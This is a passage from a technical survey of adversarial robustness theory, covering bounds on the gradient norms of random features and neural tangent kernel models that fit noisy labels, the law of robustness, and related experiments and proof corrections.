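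| Random features, infinite width | n/d below a constant less than 1 | √n | Yes, with ReLU |
| NTK, infinite width | n/d below a constant less than 1 | √n | Only the lower bound is proved |
| Random features, finite width | m proportional to d | √n | Yes, if n is also proportional to d, except at m = n |
| NTK, finite width | m proportional to d, n at least of order m | √(n/m) | Only the lower bound is proved |

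The NTK rows describe networks that train only the first layer. At finite width, such a network has md trainable weights, compared with m for a random features model, so its bound is lower. At m = n, the random features interpolator's gradient exceeds the bound, because it tends to infinity even when divided by √n.

Dohmatob also gives a version of the bound for a two-layer network whose first-layer weights W are fixed in advance but need not be random. This bound is proportional to √(nd/m) times a factor that measures how well conditioned W is. The factor can be computed from unlabelled inputs, so in principle the bound can be evaluated for a first layer taken from a trained network.

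The orthogonal example makes a good test of the formula. Let g = 1/(1 + nλ) be the fraction of each label that ridge regression fits. The gradient is g√n and the training error is (1 − g)². The theorem's right-hand side, without its constant, is therefore

(1 − (1 − g)²)√n = (2 − g) · g√n,

which is between one and two times the true gradient. The bound holds with c = 1/2 and follows the true gradient to within a factor of two at every penalty. The constant can't be dropped: at nλ = 1 the right-hand side without it is 7.5, and the gradient is 5.

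The bound's dependence on the amount of noise is less accurate. If the labels in the example have variance τ², the interpolator's gradient is τ√n, while the bound is proportional to τ²√n. For τ² = 0.01, the bound is too small by a factor of ten, ignoring constants. The growth rate in n is unaffected, but the bound is weak for lightly mislabelled data.

### Why small gradients cannot fit much noise

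The proof first shows that memorizing noise takes a function of large norm, and then that a large norm implies a large gradient.

The first step is to bound how well functions of norm at most R can match n random signs ξᵢ at the training inputs. The largest average match, (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢf(xᵢ), equals (R/n)√(ξᵀK(X,X)ξ). Its expected value, the Rademacher complexity, is at most R√(k/n), where k is the average diagonal entry of the kernel matrix. If these functions cannot match random signs, they cannot match label noise either. Standard learning theory then implies that, simultaneously for all functions of norm at most R, the test error exceeds the training error by at most a constant times R/√n, up to logarithms. Since the test error is never below τ², a function with training error below τ² must have a norm of at least order (τ² − training error)√n.

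A large norm need not mean a large gradient at typical inputs, because the function could be steep only in tiny regions. The second step rules this out with the Poincaré inequality, which on the unit sphere says roughly that G² is at least d times the variance of f(x). For f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢK(xᵢ, x), that quantity is cᵀCc, where C is d times the covariance matrix of the n values K(xᵢ, x) at a random input x. The squared norm of the same function is cᵀK(X,X)c. Comparing the two gives

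G² ≥ ‖f‖² · (smallest eigenvalue of C) / (largest eigenvalue of K(X,X)).

It remains to show that this ratio does not vanish as n and d grow. If K(x, x′) = φ(⟨x, x′⟩), the smallest eigenvalue of C tends to φ′(0)²(1 − √(n/d))², where φ′(0) is the strength of the kernel's linear part. When n is below d, only this part varies much at new inputs. Kernels from ReLU, tanh and the Gaussian error function have a linear part, as do the Gaussian and Laplace kernels. The absolute-value activation gives x and −x the same features, so its kernel has no linear part and the theorem does not apply to it at infinite width. A model with this activation still fits the noise, but with high-degree terms that are small away from the training inputs.

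The factor 1 − √(n/d) goes to zero as n approaches d, but the interpolator's gradient actually grows there, so the vanishing factor is a weakness of the proof. For linear models, Dohmatob removes this weakness with a second argument that does not involve the condition number of the training inputs.

The published proof also has a gap for the plain ReLU because it assumes that the largest eigenvalue of K(X,X) is bounded. ReLU outputs are never negative, so nearly all the off-diagonal entries are close to φ(0) = 1/π, and the matrix has an eigenvalue near n/π. Subtracting the activation's mean removes this eigenvalue and fixes the proof. The lower bound for the minimum-norm interpolator holds even without centring, since noisy labels have only a small component along the corresponding eigenvector.

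### When the labels also carry a signal

With ‖β‖ ≤ 1 and inputs of length 1, the signal ⟨β, x⟩ has variance at most 1/d, so the theorem's labels are almost entirely noise in high dimension. The true function has a slope of at most 1, so a model with a gradient of order √n is much steeper than the true function. A linear target whose values have variance 1 would need a slope of √d. This exceeds √n when n is below d, so the bound no longer separates a model that fits the noise from the true function.

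An exact calculation for linear regression shows what happens in that case. Return to the benchmark with Gaussian inputs of length about √d, ‖β‖ = 1 and τ² = 0.5. For n below d, the minimum-norm interpolator has

G² ≈ n/d + τ² n/(d − n).

The first term comes from the part of the signal that the interpolator recovers, which lies in the span of the training inputs. The second comes from the noise and equals the variance term in the ordinary test error, so on this problem the noise raises the squared gradient and the test error by the same amount.

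| n/d | Squared gradient from signal | Squared gradient from noise | Total | Test error on noisy labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 4.50 | 5.40 | 5.10 |

The true function has a squared gradient length of 1 and a test error of 0.5. At n = d/2 the interpolator's gradient has the same length, but its component orthogonal to β, which consistent attacks can exploit, has a squared length of about 0.75. The gradient's total length clearly indicates memorization only as n approaches d, where the term τ²n/(d − n) diverges.

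### Peaks in the gradient

Dohmatob tested the tradeoff on simulated data with a linear signal and noise of standard deviation 0 to 1. The infinite-width experiment used d = 500, no ridge penalty and 100 to 1000 samples. The random features experiment used d = 300, with 100 to 1000 neurons and 200 to 1000 samples. The NTK experiment used d = 50, m = 40 and up to about 3000 samples. Each gradient norm is an average over 500 fresh inputs. The ReLU results lie close to straight lines when plotted against (τ² − training error)√n, with √(n/m) replacing √n for the finite-width NTK, as the theorems predict. The curve for the absolute-value activation at infinite width is flat.

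At certain sample sizes, the gradient norm of the finite-width models rises sharply above the straight lines. It can rise and fall more than once as n grows. Earlier work had found this pattern, called multiple descent, in test error, and Dohmatob was the first to report it for robustness. The gradient norm and the test error peak at the same sample sizes. More label noise makes the peaks higher. Ridge penalties between 0.00001 and 0.001, in the scaling of the experiments, lower the gradient norm and remove the peaks.

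In the NTK experiment, the main peak is at n = md = 2000, where the number of samples equals the number of trainable weights. Dohmatob also reports a peak at n = m = 40 for tanh and the error function. The evidence for this second peak is weak, because the sample sizes started at 20 and rose in steps of 100, so the experiment did not test n = 40.

The random features plots use 600 neurons and have peaks at n = d = 300 and n = m = 600. The peak at n = m has been proved. The average gradient norm is of the same order as ‖a‖, the length of the output weight vector, and Mei and Montanari's formula for ‖a‖ diverges there when the penalty is zero. Dohmatob did not explain the peak at n = d, but approximating the kernel matrix by a linear part plus a multiple of the identity suggests a cause. Near n = d the linear part has eigenvalues close to zero, and only the identity term, which comes from the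 nonlinear part of the activation and acts as a ridge penalty, keeps the fit stable. This term is small for nearly linear activations, such as tanh and the error function, so they should have the tallest peaks at n = d.

The paper's text instead says that all activations peak at n = d and only tanh and the error function peak at n = m. But its theorem predicts a divergence at n = m for ReLU too, so the text probably swaps the two peaks.

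### The law of robustness

The bounds above concern functions that kernel methods can produce. Other work studies how small the Lipschitz constant of an interpolating function can be if training may choose any function in a given class. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) conjectures that a two-layer network with m neurons that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m). Fitting the labels with no limit on the slope takes far fewer than n neurons.

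Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general statement. Take any class of functions described by p parameters, where the output varies smoothly with the parameters and the parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d. With high probability, every function in the class whose training error is below τ² has

Lipschitz constant ≥ c · ((τ² − training error)/τ) · √(nd/p),

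up to logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a bounded slope takes about nd. A fully trained two-layer network has about md parameters, which gives the conjectured √(n/m). Dohmatob's finite-width bounds grow at the same rates, since p is m for random features, with m proportional to d, and md for the NTK. They are stronger in one respect, because they bound the average slope and not just the steepest one.

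The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its mean by much more than L/√d at a random input. Uniform inputs on the sphere and Gaussian inputs both satisfy this condition. Suppose the labels are random signs. A fixed function with a moderate L is nearly constant across inputs, so it cannot often be near 1 at some inputs and near −1 at others. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithms, a class with p bounded parameters behaves like a finite collection of roughly exp(p) functions, so if p is much smaller than nd/L², probably none of them fits the data.

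About nd parameters are also enough. In the orthogonal example, let the labels be ±1 and give each training input its own neuron:

f(x) = Σᵢ 2yᵢ max(⟨xᵢ, x⟩ − 1/2, 0).

Each neuron outputs its label at its own input and zero at the others. At most three neurons are active at any input of length 1, so the slope never exceeds 2√3, or about 3.5, however large n is. The linear interpolator of the same labels has slope √n. The network needs nd weights, d for each of its n neurons. Bubeck and Sellke use a similar sum of local bumps to show that their bound is essentially the best possible.

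At a random fresh input in high dimension, these neurons are almost certainly all off, so the gradient is zero. Interpolating functions can therefore have an exponentially small average gradient, which is why Bubeck and Sellke need the Lipschitz constant in their theorem. Dohmatob can bound the average gradient only because kernels with a linear part fit each noisy label partly with a slope that extends over the whole input space, instead of producing such isolated bumps.

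Later work has relaxed the assumptions. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region. They also proved that every interpolating function, whatever its number of parameters, has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), a bound that matters only when n is exponentially large in d. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) has a version for classifiers, which again need about nd parameters to combine low training error with stable predictions.

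The original conjecture allows weights of any size, which Bubeck and Sellke's theorem does not cover. They showed that the law fails for three-layer networks with unbounded weights. For two layers, *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. The proof uses the fact that the kinks of different neurons lie on different hyperplanes and so cannot cancel. If the whole function has slope at most L, no single kink can change the slope by more than 2L, so large weights do not help. The bound without the logarithm remains open, as do most cases with other activations.

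The factor d in the parameter count depends on how strongly the inputs concentrate. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies inputs with heavier, exponential tails, such as vectors of independent Laplace variables. The original rate holds when p times a logarithmic factor is at most a constant multiple of n. For larger models, the bound falls to order n√d/p, so a bounded slope requires only about n√d parameters. Peter constructs a case that attains this weaker bound, so it is not a limitation of the proof.

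### What a parameter count cannot settle

By the law, a class needs at least nd parameters to contain a smooth interpolating function. Having more than nd is not sufficient, because some classes still contain no such function, and training may not find one where it exists. In the extreme case of infinitely wide ReLU random features, p is infinite and the law's lower bound is zero, yet for n below d the minimum-norm interpolator has an average gradient of order √n. Bombari and colleagues show that finite random features models do not attain the law's bound at any large width, while some finite NTK models do.

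Bubeck and Sellke nonetheless apply the count to real data, in a comparison they call highly speculative. The handwritten-digit dataset MNIST has 60,000 images, and they estimate its effective dimension at between 15 and 150, well below the 784 pixels in each image. This predicts that a robust model needs between one and ten million parameters. In earlier experiments on adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. The agreement is rough, and those experiments measured test accuracy under a different kind of attack, not training error and slope.

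A smooth interpolator may still do poorly under attack on fresh data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between adversarial training error and adversarial test risk. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the adversarial training error is at most (√(training error) + Lr)², because an attack of radius r changes the output by at most Lr. The adversarial test risk is at least τ². If L and r are small, a model that memorizes its labels therefore looks much more robust on the training set than it is on fresh inputs.

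The target also affects how many parameters are needed. On isoperimetric inputs of length 1, a target that varies by a fixed amount needs a slope of order √d, and if the fitted function can be that steep, the law requires only p of order n. The requirement of nd parameters is most relevant to data that fall into separate clusters, which Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers. There the target can vary between clusters with a modest slope, and the extra parameters are needed to fit the noise within each cluster smoothly.

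Both the law and Dohmatob's tradeoff apply only when the training error is below τ², and their lower bounds fall to zero at τ². The true function has a training error close to τ², and so does any good model that has not fitted the noise. In the orthogonal example, the zero function has no gradient, no parameters and the lowest possible test error. Neither result is therefore a reason to prefer large models to small ones that do not interpolate. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model.

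## Whether more width makes an ordinarily trained model robust

A random features model has one trainable parameter per neuron, so with far more than nd neurons it meets the parameter count in the law of robustness. A smooth interpolating function may then exist, but ordinary training may not find it. In 2023, Bombari and colleagues analysed two kinds of minimum-norm interpolator fitted to clean inputs. They showed that no amount of width bounds the sensitivity of a random features model with a typical activation. For NTK regression with an even activation, meaning σ(−z) = σ(z), enough width does bound the sensitivity, which falls at the rate in the law.

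The two theorems have different conditions, listed here without logarithmic factors:

| | Random features | NTK regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | smooth, with an average slope that is not zero | even, with a derivative that changes at a bounded rate |
| Width | m well above both n and d | m at most of order d |
| Samples | n below d^(3/2) | n well below md |
| Labels | must contain noise | any labels of typical size 1 |
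| Sensitivity at a fresh input | at least of order n^(1/6) | at most of order √(nd/p) if n is at most of order m |

Here p is the number of trainable parameters, and the average slope is E[σ′(G)] for a standard Gaussian G. Inputs have length √d and mean zero, and satisfy the isoperimetry condition that Bubeck and Sellke used.

### The proof for random features

Let Φ be the n × m matrix of features at the training inputs. For a fresh input z, let D be the m × d matrix whose row j is σ′(⟨wⱼ, z⟩)wⱼ, the gradient of neuron j. The minimum-norm interpolator has output weights Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y, so its gradient at z is

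∇f(z) = Ay, with A = DᵀΦᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix A doesn't depend on the labels. To get the labels out of the bound altogether, Bombari and colleagues use the noise. Averaged over the noise ε, the squared length of Aε is τ²‖A‖²_F, where ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The target function adds a vector of its own to the gradient, but that vector is independent of the noise, and A spreads the noise over many directions, so the two can't cancel by much. With high probability,

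sensitivity ≥ (τ/2)·√d·‖A‖_F,

whatever the target is. Without noise the bound is zero.

Next they separate the kernel from the test input. Neurons whose average output is not zero give ΦΦᵀ one very large eigenvalue, of order mn, which would make the bound useless. Subtracting each feature's average removes this eigenvalue and changes ‖A‖_F by at most order √(n + d)/d. With Φ̃ for the centred features,

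‖A‖_F ≥ ‖DᵀΦ̃ᵀ‖_F / (largest eigenvalue of Φ̃Φ̃ᵀ) − C√(n + d)/d.

Bombari and colleagues call DᵀΦ̃ᵀ the interaction matrix. It has one column per training input, and column i is

Σⱼ σ′(⟨wⱼ, z⟩) σ̃(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩) wⱼ,

where σ̃ is the centred activation. With an increasing activation, neurons that point towards xᵢ get positive weights and neurons that point away get negative ones, so the sum leans towards xᵢ. In high dimension z and xᵢ are nearly orthogonal, and integrating over the random weights gives approximately

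(m/d)·μ₁²·xᵢ, with μ₁ = E[σ′(G)].

Integration by parts gives E[σ′(G)] = E[Gσ(G)], so this μ₁ is the coefficient of the activation's linear part in Gaussian equivalence. Each column has length μ₁²m/√d, so the n columns together have Frobenius norm μ₁²m√(n/d).

The largest eigenvalue of Φ̃Φ̃ᵀ is at most of order m(n + d)/d, which is of order mn/d when n is at least d. Leaving out constants, the sensitivity is therefore at least

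τ · √d · m√(n/d) · d/(mn) = τd/√n.

The width m cancels because adding neurons scales the interaction matrix and the kernel by the same factor. If n is below d, the largest eigenvalue is of order m instead, and the bound becomes τ√n, the rate Dohmatob found for infinitely wide models.

The exponent 1/6 comes from the condition that the sample size n is below d^(3/2). Under this condition, d exceeds n^(2/3), so d/√n exceeds n^(1/6). The same condition keeps the centring error, of order √n/d, below the main term, of order √(d/n).

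So n^(1/6) describes the worst case in the permitted range. With d = 1000, d/√n is about 32 at n = 1000 and about 6 at n = 30,000. In a fixed dimension, adding samples beyond n = d lowers the bound, which grows with n only if the dimension grows too.

### What extra width removes

Widening the model should lower its sensitivity until the slope of its linear component dominates, and then make little difference. For ReLU random features, the squared gradient norm is ¼‖Wᵀa‖² + ¼‖a‖², where the first term is the squared slope of the linear component and the second comes from neurons switching on and off. For a very wide interpolator, ‖a‖² = yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y is at most of order n/m, because every eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ is at least of order m. The second term therefore adds at most order √(nd/m) to the sensitivity, which is the rate in the law of robustness and goes to zero as the width m grows. The linear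 slope remains, because even an infinitely wide model fits the noise partly with a slope.

Bombari and colleagues observed this pattern in experiments. They trained random features models on Gaussian inputs with d = 1000 and on two classes each of the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 400, 800 or 1600 samples and averaging over ten trials. On Gaussian inputs, the sensitivity levels off at large widths with the tanh activation, but with x² it is much lower and keeps falling as m grows. The two activations also differ clearly on the image data. In a second set of experiments, they found the same contrast between softplus, a smoothed ReLU, and the cosine.

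### Activations without a linear part

Both x² and the cosine are even, so their derivatives are odd and average to zero. The main term of the interaction matrix then vanishes, and the proof gives no useful lower bound. (The theorem excludes x² in any case, since its slope is unbounded, but the cosine satisfies all the other assumptions.)

A rough calculation suggests that two contributions to the sensitivity remain. Having finitely many neurons contributes about √(nd/m), and the quadratic part of the kernel contributes about √(n/d), because it also fits some of the noise in a way that affects fresh inputs. At the sample sizes in the Gaussian experiments, √(n/d) is between 0.6 and 1.3, and the finite-width contribution falls to that level only when m is about d², or one million. That would explain why the x² curves keep falling. It also means that an even activation gives low sensitivity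 only while n is not much larger than d.

### NTK regression with an even activation

The network in the second theorem has m hidden neurons, and training changes only its first layer, so p = md. Half of the output weights are fixed at 1 and half at −1. The two halves start with identical first-layer weights, which makes the network's output zero everywhere before training. The sensitivity of the trained model is at most of order

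log m · (1 + √(n/m)) · √(n/m).

If n is at most of order m, this is √(n/m) = √(nd/p) up to the logarithm.

The proof multiplies four upper bounds. When n is at most m, the input length is √d, the interaction matrix stretches no vector by more than order √(md)·log m, the inverse kernel matrix has norm of order 1/(md), and the label vector has length of order √n. Evenness matters for the interaction matrix, which contains the sums

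Σⱼ σ′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩) σ′(⟨wⱼ, z⟩).

If σ′ averages to zero, the terms have nearly random signs and the sum is of order √m. Otherwise the sum is of order m, and for n below d the same multiplication gives √n, which doesn't fall with width. In the Gaussian experiments, the sensitivity of the NTK model with tanh levels off at about ten times that of the model with x², whose sensitivity keeps falling. Bombari and colleagues conjecture that the symmetry of the activation may be essential. But the calculation uses only the zero average of σ′, so some non-even activations may also work.

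In the lazy regime, gradient descent on the full network reaches a similar solution if the starting weights are suitably rescaled. The theorem therefore also confirms a second conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, that some two-layer networks attain the law's rate, although it concerns the slope at a typical test input instead of the steepest slope anywhere. This confirmation holds only when there are at least about as many neurons as samples. With fewer neurons, the upper bound is of order n/m, which is larger than the law's √(n/m).

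The earlier example with one ReLU neuron per training input already attains the √(n/m) rate for the steepest slope at m = n. Shmalo says it is still open whether two-layer networks with far fewer neurons than samples can attain this rate, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

### What an even activation gives up

Each feature of the NTK model is a coordinate of x multiplied by σ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩). If σ is even, both factors change sign when x does, so the trained model satisfies f(−x) = f(x) and cannot represent an odd function. The benchmark target ⟨β, x⟩ is odd. Since x and −x are equally likely in the benchmark, no even function predicts the target better than the constant zero, and the test error on noisy labels cannot fall below 1.5. Random features models with an even activation have the same limitation.

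An even target would not help at the sample sizes where the theorem bounds the sensitivity. The theorem requires m to be at most of order d, and the sensitivity stays bounded only if n is at most of order m, so the number of samples n is at most of order d. A kernel method needs about d² samples to learn a quadratic function, and an even kernel cannot learn a linear part first. The model fits its training labels but is almost constant on new inputs, as any model with bounded sensitivity must be on such data.

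For isotropic data, the theorem shows that wide networks can memorize labels without becoming sensitive, but not that they can learn a useful function and stay insensitive. When n is of order d, only the linear part of the kernel can learn anything beyond a constant, and that part also makes the model sensitive to noise.

With real images, however, an even function can separate the classes, because the negative of an input need not look like any other input. Centring the data makes this harder. If two classes are equally common, subtracting the overall mean puts the two class means at opposite points v and −v, where an even function takes the same value. The model would then have to use other differences between the classes. The published plots show only sensitivity, so we can't tell from them how well the x² models classify.

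### Comparison with the true function

The result for random features should also be compared with the sensitivity of the true function, which is about √d on the benchmark. The lower bound τd/√n drops below this once n exceeds τ²d, so a model can be "not robust" in the theorem's sense and still be less sensitive than the true function.

One can calculate how an infinitely wide model compares. With the centred ReLU, no ridge penalty and n proportional to d, the interpolator's gradient at fresh inputs is nearly the constant vector

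θ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + 0.36d·I)⁻¹y,

where 0.36 is the ratio of μ₂² to μ₁². This is linear ridge regression, and its standard high-dimensional formulas give these values for ‖β‖ = 1 and τ² = 0.5:

| n/d | Squared gradient from signal | Squared gradient from noise | Total | Part orthogonal to β | Test error on noisy labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 1.08 |
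| 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| True function | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

At all four sample sizes, the interpolator is less steep than the true function. The implicit ridge penalty shrinks the slope and prevents the divergence that occurs in plain linear interpolation at n = d. More noise would change this comparison, since doubling τ² would raise the total at n/d = 1.6 to about 1.

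The part orthogonal to β is a better measure of what has gone wrong, because consistent attacks can exploit only this part. It is substantial when n is close to d and small at n = 10d. For attacks of a fixed radius, the damage from noise in a very wide model is therefore largest when n is comparable to d, and it becomes small when n is many times larger than d. For attacks of a fixed fraction of the input length, the sensitivity stays large however much data there is, but with plenty of data most of it comes from learning the target correctly.

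### More samples than d^(3/2)

Bombari and colleagues leave open whether their theorem needs n to be below d^(3/2). The polynomial expansion of the kernel suggests that the answer depends on the activation. When n is well above d, a very wide model fits its linear part almost as ordinary least squares would, and noise in the fitted slope adds about τd/√n to the sensitivity. The quadratic part adds about τ√(n/d). For an activation with both parts, such as softplus, the combined contribution is smallest near n = d^(3/2), where it is of order d^(1/4), and rises again as n approaches d². For such activations, the sensitivity would still grow without bound as d increases throughout this range, so the theorem's conclusion should hold.

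The tanh activation is odd, so it has no quadratic part. Its cubic part adds only about τ√n/d, so the total contribution of the noise would fall to a constant when n reaches about d². The condition on n could then be relaxed but not dropped. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for infinite width, not proofs.

### Other measures and other models

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, seemingly reach the opposite conclusion, that wide random features kernels can be robust. They judge a kernel by its Bayes free energy, the negative log of the probability that the corresponding Gaussian process assigns to the training labels. With a suitable penalty and moderate noise, this quantity reaches its lowest possible value as width grows. They argue that a kernel that fits the data distribution well will also have high uncertainty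 on unusual inputs, so a user can detect an attack. Their criterion doesn't involve perturbing the input, and a model can meet it while its predictions remain easy to change.

Wilson and colleagues also object to slope-based measures in general. A good interpolator can be a smooth function plus narrow spikes at the training points, and the spikes make the Lipschitz constant huge but do little harm. This is a fair criticism of the Lipschitz constant, but it applies less to sensitivity at a fresh input, which in high dimension is rarely near a spike. The slope in the random features theorem extends over the whole input space.

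In experiments on other models, larger models are often more robust. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) attributes earlier contradictory findings on deep networks to attacks whose effectiveness nobody had checked, and finds that larger networks are more robust when the attacks are verified. Those networks can learn their features, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports that image classifiers with frozen random features become more robust as the number of features grows for a Gaussian kernel, but not for a Laplacian one. Such an improvement is compatible with the theorem, which rules out bounded sensitivity at large width but allows sensitivity to fall as smaller models are widened.

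## Loss of robustness without label noise: the target function and the starting weights

Bombari and colleagues' lower bound for random features is zero when the labels contain no noise. A trained model can still have a large gradient, either because the target function is steep or because training has left part of the random starting network in place. Dohmatob and Bietti isolated these effects in 2022 by assuming unlimited data, so that label noise has no influence on the fitted model.

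### A quadratic target and unlimited data

The setting comes from Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*. Inputs are standard Gaussian, and the target is

f⋆(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B),

where B is a symmetric d × d matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Subtracting the trace gives the target mean zero. The width m and the dimension d grow together with m/d fixed. Two ratios describe a fitted function f:

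normalized test error = E(f(x) − f⋆(x))² / E f⋆(x)²,

normalized gradient energy = E‖∇f(x)‖² / E‖∇f⋆(x)‖².

The second ratio, the energy, is the squared average gradient norm divided by that of the target. The zero function has error 1 and energy 0, and the target has error 0 and energy 1. The denominators are 2‖B‖² for the error and 4‖B‖² for the energy, where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of B.

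Take first a network that trains all its first-layer weights outside the lazy regime, f(x) = Σⱼ ⟨wⱼ, x⟩² + s. With m neurons it can represent xᵀAx for any matrix A that has rank at most m and no negative eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent, with a fresh sample at every step, converges to the best such approximation of B, which keeps the m largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. If b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues, let

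q = (b₁² + … + b_m²) / (b₁² + … + b_d²).

The normalized gradient energy then tends to q and the normalized test error to 1 − q, so each extra neuron lowers the error by exactly as much as it raises the gradient energy. Once m reaches the rank of B, the network equals the target and adding neurons changes neither quantity.

Suppose a quarter of the eigenvalues are 4, half are 2 and a quarter are 1. Their squares are 16, 4 and 1. A network with m = d/4 keeps only the largest group, so q = 16/(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 0.64 and the error is 0.36. Doubling the width to d/2 raises q to 0.80.

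The sum equals 1 by Pythagoras' theorem. The function xᵀAx − tr(A) has variance 2‖A‖² and gradient energy 4‖A‖², so the energy of a centred quadratic function is twice its variance. In an unpenalized least-squares fit, the error is uncorrelated with the fitted function if the model can rescale its output freely. The variances of the fit and the error therefore add to the variance of the target. The same argument works for any model that fits centred quadratics by least squares.

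### Random features and the neural tangent model

In the random features version, Dohmatob and Bietti draw the first-layer weights from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Γ, scaled so that the weights have length close to 1. The covariance may favour some directions over others. How well it suits the target depends on the alignment

α = tr(BΓ) / (‖B‖‖Γ‖),

the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. For the activation σ(z) = z² − 1, their theorem gives

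normalized gradient energy = α² · ‖Γ‖² / (‖Γ‖² + 1/m),

and the test error is again 1 minus this. (The published corollary for this activation loses a term of the theorem. With Γ = I/d and m = d, it gives α²/9 instead of α²/2.)

Each neuron contributes a multiple of the matrix wⱼwⱼᵀ to the fit. A symmetric d × d matrix has about d²/2 free entries, far more than the number of neurons, so the network can't reproduce B in detail. The best fit gives the neurons nearly equal output weights, so the result is roughly a multiple of Γ, the average of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ, plus random errors that shrink as m grows. For m much larger than d, the energy tends to α² and the error to 1 − α². The model learns the target completely only if Γ is proportional to B, which would require knowing the target in advance.

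If the weights have no preferred direction, Γ = I/d and the model learns only a multiple of ‖x‖² − d. In the example, this captures 81% of the target's variance because B has only positive eigenvalues and so resembles the identity. On a sphere of radius √d, ‖x‖² − d is zero, so the model would learn nothing. This agrees with the earlier rule that random features on the sphere need about d² neurons to fit a quadratic.

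For other activations, the error and energy sum to exactly 1 only in the limit of large m/d, although Dohmatob and Bietti state this for any fixed ratio. For the absolute value with its mean subtracted, m = d and B proportional to the identity, their theorem gives an error of 0.53 and an energy of 0.56, which sum to 1.09. The sum exceeds 1 because the kinks of the neurons add slope that doesn't help to fit the target.

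The neural tangent model linearizes the first layer around random weights. Leaving out the function that the network computes at the start, it has the form 2Σⱼ ⟨vⱼ, x⟩⟨wⱼ, x⟩ − c, where the vectors vⱼ and the constant c are learned. It can match every part of B except the block that acts only on the directions orthogonal to all the wⱼ. With weights that have no preferred direction, ρ = m/d below 1 and β = tr(B)²/(d‖B‖²), Ghorbani and colleagues obtained the error

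(1 − ρ)²(1 − β) + (1 − ρ)β.

The error reaches zero at m = d. β measures how closely B aligns with the identity, so it equals α² for weights with no preferred direction. By the Pythagorean theorem, the gradient energy is 1 minus the error. Dohmatob and Bietti's published formula for the energy agrees with this when β = 1 or m ≥ d. Otherwise the formula gives too low a value, because the proof halves the part of the fit that connects the span of the weights with its complement.

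These are the gradient energies for the example, where β = 0.81. In every cell the test error is 1 minus the number shown.

| m/d | Fully trained | Neural tangent | Random features, Γ proportional to B | Random features, Γ = I/d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| very large | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

### Is a flatter model more robust?

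No model in the table has a larger gradient than the target function. The models with small gradients have them because they failed to learn part of the target, and it's doubtful that this counts as robustness.

The error and energy of a least-squares fit sum to 1, but other functions can have a smaller sum. Half the true function, ½f⋆, has an error of 0.25 and an energy of 0.25. For any function, √error + √energy is at least 1, and the multiples of f⋆ between 0 and f⋆ attain this minimum. At an error of 0.36, the fully trained network in the example has an energy of 0.64, while a scaled-down copy of f⋆ has an energy of only 0.16.

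Adversarial risk also ranks the models differently from their gradients. Scale the target to variance 1, so that its gradient energy is 2, and suppose that an attack of radius r adds about r‖∇f(x)‖ to the absolute error. This is a good approximation when B has many eigenvalues of similar size. A least-squares fit that captures a share q of the target then has an adversarial risk of at least

(1 − q) + 2r²q,

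with equality at q = 1. For r below about 0.71 the lowest risk is at q = 1. Against weak attacks, the most accurate network is therefore also the most robust one, even though its gradient is the largest.

Accurate models have an even greater advantage under consistent attacks, which do not change the true answer. For a least-squares fit, the part of the gradient that these attacks can exploit has a normalized energy of about q(1 − q). In the example, this energy is 0.23 for the fully trained network at m = d/4, 0.16 at m = d/2 and zero at m = d.

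### A tradeoff that extra width does not remove

Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, also assume unlimited data but vary the training objective instead of the model. For each width, they minimize a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk over random features models. Varying the weight gives the best achievable pairs of the two risks.

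Their attacker has a budget for the whole test distribution and not for each input. It may shift the inputs in any way that keeps the 2-Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions within r, which means that the root mean squared displacement is at most r. Labels stay fixed. The attacker can leave some inputs alone and move others a long way, so it spends most where the error is already large. For a linear function with root mean squared error M, the adversarial risk is exactly

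(M + r‖θ‖)².

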